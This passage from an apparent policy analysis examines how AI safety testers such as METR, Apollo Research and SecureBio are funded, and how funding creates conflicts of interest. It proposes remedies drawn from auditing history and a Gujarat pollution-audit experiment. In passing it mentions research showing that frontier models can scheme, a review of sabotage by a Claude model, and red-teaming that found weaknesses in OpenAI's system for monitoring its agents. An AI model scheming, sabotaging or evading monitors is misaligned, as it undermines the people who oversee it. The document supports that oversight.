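On paper, there is a strong case that Watcher simply gives Apollo more sources of income. Suppose a tester earns $2 million from each of three developers, then sells a product to 60 other companies for $100,000 each. By the earlier formula, its effective number of payers rises from 3 to about 11. The largest client's share of income falls from a third to a sixth, so publishing something that makes a developer leave would put less of the tester's income at risk. Watcher may also help Apollo's research, since Apollo plans to study how its monitors perform on real agents and publish what it finds.

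But a product can become a company's main business without anyone cutting the testing budget. Suppose a company earns $5 million from evaluations and $1 million from a product. Evaluation income grows by 20% a year, and product income triples each year. After three years, evaluations bring in $8.6 million and the product $27 million. The company does more testing than before, but testing has fallen from 83% of its income to 24%. When both teams want the same engineer, the product team can make the better financial case.

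Apollo has also broadened its description of itself. In January it said its mission was to reduce extreme risks from frontier AI. By November, *About Apollo* described its goal as securing "frontier AI systems across development, deployment, and governance", though it still named scheming as a source of the most dangerous risks. An agent that leaks a company's passwords is a security problem and a good reason to buy Watcher, but it is rarely an extreme risk. *About Apollo* also lists Hobbhahn under both leadership and "Monitoring & Product", while someone else leads the research.

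The evidence so far shows that Apollo has added a business to its original work. Evaluations no longer come first, but it was research that replaced them, not the business. Apollo said in May that evaluation campaigns remained central because it needs to observe how frontier models behave. Staff numbers for each team and income from each activity would be much better evidence, but Apollo doesn't publish either.

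### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Investors in Apollo openly hope to make money. Donors to AI safety groups usually don't, but some also own shares in an AI developer. In 2026, critics raised this concern about METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices.

In September, Kevin Bass, a newsletter writer, claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. He called for Congress to investigate. Protos reported that his post had drawn nearly five million views, but did not check whether it was accurate.

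Parts of the claim are well supported. Moskovitz and Tuna put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, and Moskovitz responded to criticism by saying that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought no personal benefit. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. The correction is fair, but a couple whose nonprofit holds billions of dollars of shares can afford to give away more through another.

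The connection to METR is much weaker. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its donors. itbb's *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter article, says METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy) in 2022 but that METR has since sought other donors. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a looser connection than owning shares.

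METR's general answer to doubts about its independence is that it relies on a wide range of donors. But its ban on gifts from developers' employees doesn't cover outside investors, so someone who owned 1% of Anthropic but had never worked there could apparently still donate.

Bass's argument would apply better to SecureBio, which has relied mainly on Coefficient's grants and is reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report. If Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit holds $12 billion of Anthropic shares, a report that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit $120 million, about 13 times Coefficient's reported grants to SecureBio. But Moskovitz and Tuna have spent years funding work on the dangers of AI, and a tester that hid those dangers would waste their money. There is no public evidence that they or Coefficient have asked SecureBio to change a finding.

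SaferAI has a more direct connection to an investor. According to itbb, its main funder is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how it rates companies. SaferAI has no published conflict-of-interest policy, according to the article, and doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

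SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. The cuts suggest that Tallinn's money hasn't bought a flattering score, but to know whether SaferAI treats Anthropic better than its rivals, someone else would have to score the same companies by the same criteria. The article also warrants some caution because it gives $336 million both as Coefficient's AI safety grants since 2017 and as its grants to all causes since 2011.

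Donors can steer a field without owning shares in its organizations. In May 2026, the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He isn't a neutral source, because Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, but Coefficient itself has described a plan to identify gaps, recruit founders and create new organizations to fill them. A tester created this way would be following its donor's priorities from the start.

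Another conflict, according to Leicht, is that the same donors often fund both testers and policy groups that want governments to require testing, so the policy groups are in effect lobbying for their fellow grantees' income. He suggests that testers become more strictly commercial and leave advocacy for testing to others. Apollo has become a company, but it both tests and advocates for testing. Its governance team advises governments, and when it argues for embedded evaluators, it is also arguing for a service it could sell.

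### Do testers soften their findings?

Testers have published findings unfavorable to developers. In its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR criticized the survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) had done the same with its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing both versions lets readers check whether METR dropped a criticism because Anthropic had fixed the problem.

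Testers have treated OpenAI similarly. METR's *Updates* reports that one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In 2024, the year it tested OpenAI's o1 before release, Apollo published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme. OpenAI evidently didn't hold this against Apollo, whose homepage now carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of OpenAI's co-founders.

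However, an alarming result can be good publicity for both the developer and the tester. Leicht argues that the news media and the public pay most attention to frightening new abilities, and that a model misbehaving in 1% of cases makes nearly as good a headline as one misbehaving in 50%. A tester that wanted attention might therefore exaggerate a danger.

The most direct evidence that a tester softened its report comes from METR's account of its own *Frontier Risk Report*. METR sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, correcting details or adding information. This is ordinary fact-checking, and the companies had no right to approve the text. But METR also says its need for good relationships affected some of its judgments. It challenged redactions only when they seemed quite important, and it tried not to invite comparisons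 between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is usually good editing, but it softens the report if the tester holds praise to a lower standard than criticism. METR doesn't say whether it also removed weak claims that flattered a company. The decision not to compare the companies may matter more, because a customer or politician might want to know which of the four had the worst monitoring, and that company had the most to lose from a comparison.

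Redactions can have a similar effect even when the tester's opinion doesn't change. Some are minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its report on GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. The redactions in METR's work on Anthropic in late 2026 were much heavier.

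From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. For the study, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, saw data on training, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's account, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

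METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but it acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than was ideal. METR also could not give more detailed estimates because of the redactions, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He also said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

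METR's behaviour partly supports him. It estimated a 1.9-times acceleration on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with a recent model, because METR included unreleased models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of the report, said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, even though Anthropic lets her colleagues into its offices.

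But the report is a poor test of whether METR would publish something that cost Anthropic a lot of money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. News that it was improving its models twice as fast as before would alarm people who worry about AI, but might well attract investors.

### The cases nobody sees

Published criticism shows that testers sometimes criticize developers, but not how often they hold back, because the reports that would reveal this are the least likely to be published. Suppose testers complete 20 evaluations, five of them harsh, and developers block three of the harsh ones. Two of the 17 published reports, or 12%, would be harsh, compared with 25% of all 20 evaluations.

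Readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and then quietly withdrawn because it disliked a private draft. A tester might also drop a criticism before writing it down, or avoid a question whose answer could end its relationship with a company. Even a leaked draft wouldn't show that either had happened.

The missing cases could also make testers look worse than they are. A tester may have persuaded a developer to delay a model or repair a safeguard, but been barred by a confidentiality agreement from saying so. Outsiders would see only a mild report on the repaired model and might conclude that the tester had been lenient.

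A fair test would compare the findings of testers who have the same access to the same model but different sources of money. No published study has done this for frontier AI, though researchers did something similar with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Until someone does, a clean public record doesn't show that a tester is honest, because misconduct may have gone unnoticed or been hidden.

### What Arthur Andersen can and can't show

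A tester can have a stronger incentive to give a company good results if it also sells that company other services. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, roughly $52 million, of which about $25 million was for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen would have risked both sources of income if it had refused to approve Enron's accounts. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, the US Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

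AI testers have no such ban, and Apollo Research's published conflict-of-interest rules don't mention product sales. If a developer paid Apollo $500,000 for evaluations and $2 million for Watcher, a harsh evaluation could put both at risk.

Accenture's position is closer to Andersen's, because Anthropic is paying it to provide embedded evaluators while the two companies also work on a joint safeguards project. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government money would be a better way to pay for such work.

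The comparison doesn't fit METR nearly as well, since METR earns nothing from developers and has no partners who share its profits. Andersen also had established accounting rules to apply, and the law required Enron to have an auditor. Testers are still working out what a good evaluation of a frontier model should include, so it would be harder to prove that a tester had approved a model it should have rejected.

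Enron's bankruptcy also gave investigators a reason and the legal power to read Andersen's internal messages and compare them with the accounts it had approved. Outsiders have had no such chance to compare an AI tester's private doubts with its published report.

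## Which funding arrangements would make testers less fragile?

A tester can lose its funding suddenly, or keep it by giving its payers what they want. A good funding arrangement should therefore prevent sudden closure, limit the payers' influence, and leave the tester free to choose its work. These aims can conflict. For instance, a large fee paid in advance could keep a tester open for a year but commit all its staff to one developer's questions.

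### What a tester can do alone

The simplest protection is savings. Charities often set a reserve target as a fixed number of months of spending, but the right number depends on who might leave and how long it would take to replace them:

reserve target = yearly income at risk × months to replace it ÷ 12 + cost of closing

The hypothetical tester spends $10 million a year, gets $4 million of that from donor A, and would need $1 million to close in an orderly way. If a new grant takes nine months to arrive, the tester needs $4 million in usable reserves to survive losing A, or just under five months of spending. To survive losing client B's $3 million fee as well, it needs $6.25 million, or seven and a half months of spending. If it also has to replace B's free credits, it needs $8.5 million.

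If the tester saved 5% of its income each year, it would take eight years to reach even the lowest of these targets. A donor could speed this up with a grant meant for reserves, but that money wouldn't pay for any testing, and a tester with enough saved to cover a year's costs may look as if it needs no more help. Reserves also reduce clients' influence, because a tester that can afford to lose a client can more easily publish a harsh finding.

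Longer grants give a tester more time to find the next one. In a 2025 call for proposals to improve AI evaluations, Open Philanthropy expected grants to typically range from $0.2 million to $5 million and last six months to two years. If a new grant takes nine months to secure, a tester with a one-year grant has to start applying after three months, while one with a three-year grant can work for 27 months first. If the grant also isn't tied to a particular project, the tester can choose its research and change direction when a new danger appears. The donor gives up the power to leave early if the work is poor, so it may want conditions. It can require the tester to publish its accounts, for example, as long as no condition depends on what the tester finds.

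It also helps if grants end at different times. Suppose three donors each give a tester $2 million a year for three years. If all the grants end in the same month, the tester could lose $6 million a year at once, but if one ends each year, it would normally lose no more than $2 million. A new tester can arrange this by asking its first three donors for grants of one, two and three years. Staggered dates don't help if a donor goes bankrupt, as FTX's grantees discovered.

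A cap on any payer's share of a tester's income is harder to apply. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their yearly fees as a threat to their independence, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that such low limits would suit frontier AI. A 15% cap requires at least seven payers. A tester whose only income was fees from the five developers that METR names would get at least 20% of it from one of them. The tester could sell other services to other companies, as Apollo Research does, but those services might become its main business.

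A strict cap could also leave a tester with much less money. If Epoch AI had limited Coefficient Giving to 25% of its listed donations, it could have accepted only about $730,000 from Coefficient instead of $47.8 million, because its other donors gave little. A more practical rule would limit how much of the permanent payroll depends on one payer. A tester could accept a larger grant and put the excess into reserves or one-off work, such as writing new tasks. If the donor stopped giving, the tester would grow more slowly but could keep most of its staff.

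Testers can also ask clients to pay in advance. A developer that has already paid $500,000 can't withhold the money after reading a harsh draft. But the tester may have to refund the fee if it doesn't do the work, so it shouldn't count the money as usable reserves until the work is done.

The fee should never depend on the results, but Brundage and colleagues warn that this isn't enough, because the tester may still believe a favourable report will help it win the next contract. A contract covering a developer's next four models would reduce this pressure, at least until the fourth model. The contract could also require the developer to decide whether to renew before it sees the latest findings.

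### A shared standard for contracts

If only one tester insists on such terms, it may lose the work to a competitor that doesn't. In December 2025, eight organizations, including METR, SecureBio, RAND and the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on shared standards. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a public launch at which the forum planned to release a standard for independent evaluations.

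*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) describes the standard, AEF-1, as a set of minimum conditions covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it applies the access conditions by asking the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the one it will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. SecureBio also says it tells readers when it thinks its access was too limited to judge a risk.

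AEF-1 forbids fees that depend on results and requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also requires that testers be free to choose their methods and decide what counts as success.

Recusal is difficult in a field with so few specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the person leading an audit should own no shares in the company being audited, and that other team members should disclose any shares they own. Someone who has just left the company could still work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, without leading the audit.

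A shared standard can limit a developer's influence over an evaluation, but it doesn't provide money for salaries when a donor leaves. It also works only if developers accept it. SecureBio belongs to the forum but still can't publish its current review for Anthropic without approval. This may not break SecureBio's own rules, which cover assessments of models, because the review is of a risk report.

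### Paying testers from a common fund

Developers could support testing without hiring the testers themselves by paying into a common fund. In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published a proposal for such a fund, inspired by the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed the first of these associations to inspect and insure boilers.

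Under the proposal, each large developer would pay into a fund perhaps 0.05% of what it invests in facilities and equipment for general-purpose AI. The estimated payments were about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on total investment of $19 billion to $100 billion each. Donors could add more. The fund would choose and pay the testers, so no developer could reward a favourable report with another contract.

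An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This might ease concerns under competition law, which limits how rival companies may cooperate. The fund would decide which testers qualify and give them a protected way to report interference. But under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding companies and provide the initial funding. Those companies might shape the rules on who could test them.

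A voluntary fund would also be vulnerable to developers leaving. If five companies contributed equally and one withdrew after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. It could ask members to deposit three years' payments in advance, or to give two years' notice before leaving.

### What a levy would cost

A government could instead make the payments compulsory by imposing a levy. The amount it would need to raise depends on the size of the sector. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier AI safety evaluations, including those at government institutes. If 200 of them work at private testers, and each costs $500,000 a year including computing and overheads, private testing costs $100 million a year. The table divides that sum among five hypothetical developers with combined AI revenue of $150 billion.

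| Developer | AI revenue | Equal payment | Equal payment as share of revenue | Payment based on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $60 billion | $20 million | 0.03% | $40.0 million |
| Q | $50 billion | $20 million | 0.04% | $33.3 million |
| R | $30 billion | $20 million | 0.07% | $20.0 million |
| S | $8 billion | $20 million | 0.25% | $5.3 million |
| T | $2 billion | $20 million | 1.00% | $1.3 million |

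If all five companies paid the same amount, T would pay 30 times as large a share of its revenue as P, which could discourage new developers. Under a levy based on revenue, each company would pay about 0.07% of its revenue, but P and Q would then provide 73% of the money. By the earlier formula, that is equivalent to having 3.2 equal payers instead of five. This concentration matters less if the law gives payers no say over how the fund spends the money.

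Developers would also argue about what counts as AI revenue. A company that sells access to a chatbot can measure it fairly easily, but one that uses AI to choose advertisements can't. If the levy were based on investment instead, a developer that rents its computers might pay much less than one that builds its own data centres.

Even a compulsory levy could leave testers short of money. If the law fixed the rate at 0.07% and AI revenue halved, the fund's income would halve too. The fund could avoid this by setting a yearly budget and then dividing it among the developers, but they would pay a higher rate when their revenue fell. Politicians could still reduce the levy or spend it on something else, and officials could favour testers whose findings suited the government.

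Brundage and colleagues mention levies, regulator-run funds and insurer payments, but don't recommend any one model because there is so little evidence about how well these work. The best-known experiment was in a very different industry.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 factories eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 under the old rules.

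The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each treated factory.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was often too little to cover proper measurements.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
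- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges check some of the factories still audited under the old rules, to measure dishonesty there. Auditors at those factories had falsely reported about 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

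The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory didn't choose and pay them. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

Average pollution at the treated factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest factories. J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, reports a 28% reduction in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the worst polluters started so far above it. The regulator punished those factories most severely, which gave them good reason to pollute less. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity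 of about 10% of the factories that submitted audits.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but every treated auditor became eligible at the same time. The study also supplied the money in the central fund, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the audited companies pay for the fund.

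Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who cheated could lose their licences. False reports were still common. Rotating testers between developers, as the Tech Policy Press proposal recommends, may therefore achieve little if developers can still choose their next tester.

In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees, which the factories pay. According to J-PAL, software picks the auditor so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. But the state was still not repeating readings on site in 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report from 3ie, which helped to fund the study. So the 80% reduction came from a stricter system than the one Gujarat went on to use. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the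 reforms but didn't adopt them, partly because they had no system of outside auditors.

### Could someone else assign AI testers?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Frontier AI has only a handful of well-known testers, and most of them specialize. If a model needs testing for biological risks, the pool for a random draw may contain only SecureBio and one or two others. One may be too busy, and another may have a conflict of interest.

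Taking the choice of tester away from developers could make testers less fragile. If an independent body picked at random from three qualified testers, each would have a one-in-three chance of getting the developer's next model, however harsh its last report was. The developer could object to a tester for a stated reason, such as a security failure or a conflict of interest, but not because it disliked an earlier finding.

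An independent nonprofit or a regulator could assign testers from an approved list. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends accreditation and a broker to connect testers with AI companies. Accreditation would help the broker avoid sending an unqualified tester, but whoever controlled it could exclude critics. Assignment would also give testers less choice over which models they examine. To preserve some of their freedom, the broker could let them decline jobs, choose their own methods and spend part of the year on their own research.

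Back-checks would be harder for AI testing than they were in Gujarat. Two laboratories can measure the same pollutant using the same procedure, but testers don't yet agree on how to measure whether an AI model would deceive its users. A second tester could still repeat part of an evaluation. In the earlier hypothetical budget, computing and human review cost $183,000 for each later model, so repeating a fifth of the work would cost about $37,000. The second tester would also need access to the model and suitable security. It would be cheaper for the second tester to rescore a sample of the first tester's transcripts, but this wouldn't reveal whether the first tester had failed to draw out the model's full abilities.

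The law also required Gujarat's factories to submit audits, and the regulator could close a factory that refused. An AI developer can turn away an assigned tester unless a law or contract prevents it. With central payment, testers would no longer fear losing a fee, but they could still fear losing access.

### Credits promised in advance

A developer could make its free credits more dependable by promising them for several years, whatever the tester finds. An independent fund could hold the credits and distribute them, so testers wouldn't have to ask the developer for more after publishing a critical report.

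A developer's promise of credits should account for rising costs. Credits worth a fixed sum would buy only half as many tokens if prices doubled, as they roughly did with GPT-6 Astra. Promising a fixed number of tokens would avoid this loss, but newer models may also need more tokens for each task. The agreement could instead set a minimum number of full evaluations and require the developer to cover their cost.

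Credits for using a developer's models can't keep a tester open alone, because they can't pay salaries. They are also useless if the developer suspends the account or won't let the tester use them on unreleased models. A tester would have more freedom if it could use the credits for any research, including work the developer hadn't requested.

### Sharing software and security

Testers can also become less fragile by spending less. For example, they can run their evaluations on Hawk, METR's open-source platform, instead of building their own. If Hawk saved each of five small testers half an engineer's time, together they would save about $1.2 million a year at the cost per researcher given earlier. However, METR decides what to add to Hawk and pays for most of the work, so the other testers depend on its priorities. They could reduce this dependence by paying into a small maintenance fund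 and electing people to run it.

Security offers larger savings. In the earlier example, specialists, consultants, audits and monitoring cost a tester with ten staff $1 million a year, so five such testers paying separately would spend $5 million. If a shared service could do the same work for $2.5 million, each tester's total security bill would fall from 23% of its budget to 13%.

The testers could own the service together through a nonprofit, with one vote each. But anyone who broke into it might reach the secrets of all five testers and every developer they worked with. A mistake in the service could also affect several testers at once, as Irregular's faulty test environments affected several developers. The service would have to keep each tester's data separate, and developers would have to trust it. Sharing the service leaves testers free to choose their research, but it does little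 to limit the influence of whoever pays their salaries.

### The limits of a large fund

A common fund could create a new risk for the whole sector by making every tester depend on the same payer. If a tester got 80% of its income from the fund and 10% from each of two donors, its income would be as concentrated as if it had only 1.5 equal payers. A dispute at the fund could delay payments to every tester in the same month. Its managers could also steer the whole field by refusing to pay for certain kinds of research.

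One safeguard would be to limit the fund to half of any tester's income. If two donors each provided half of the rest, the effective number of payers would rise to 2.7. But some donors might stop giving once developers started paying. If the new fund provided $100 million and donors withdrew $60 million, testers would gain only $40 million and lose much of their independent support.

The fund could also save enough to keep paying testers through a dispute. A one-year reserve would cost $100 million. With a $2.5 billion endowment, the fund could pay out that amount every year by spending 4% of the endowment's value. Developers would then no longer have to renew their support, though the fund would have to avoid keeping too much of the money in AI shares. Government contracts and laws requiring outside tests could also bring in money, but a government can cancel a contract, and a law may still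 let developers choose their testers.

More money also wouldn't immediately produce more people who can do the work. If testers' total budget grew by 50% in a year but they could hire only 10% more staff, spending per person would rise by 36%. Some of that could pay for useful computing, but testers would probably spend some of it outbidding one another for the same researchers. A fund could reduce this problem by growing gradually and paying to train new specialists. Guaranteeing funding for several years might also attract people who worry about joining a small organization.

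Testers can start building reserves and negotiating longer, staggered grants now. A third party can assign testers to models only if developers or lawmakers agree. The table compares the arrangements, assuming each works as intended.

| Arrangement | Prevents sudden closure? | Limits the payer's influence? | Leaves the tester free to choose its work? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable reserves | Yes, for months | Partly | Yes | Slow to build |
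| Multi-year untied grants with staggered end dates | Yes, unless donors fail together | Partly | Yes | Donors may refuse to commit |
| Cap on each payer's share | Partly | Yes | Partly | Too few payers |
| Advance fees that don't depend on results | Briefly | Partly | No | Tester may still want the next contract |
| AI Evaluator Forum standard | No | Partly | Mainly its methods | Developers can refuse the terms |
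| Voluntary pooled fund | Partly | Yes, for individual developers | Depends on the fund | Developers can leave |
| Compulsory levy | Yes, while the law lasts | Yes, for developers | Depends on who spends it | Political control |
| Assignment by a third party | No | Yes, if developers can't refuse | Partly | Few qualified testers |
| Credits promised in advance | Partly | Partly | Yes, if untied | Can't pay staff or guarantee early access |
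| Shared software and security | Partly, by cutting costs | No | Yes | One failure can affect everyone |
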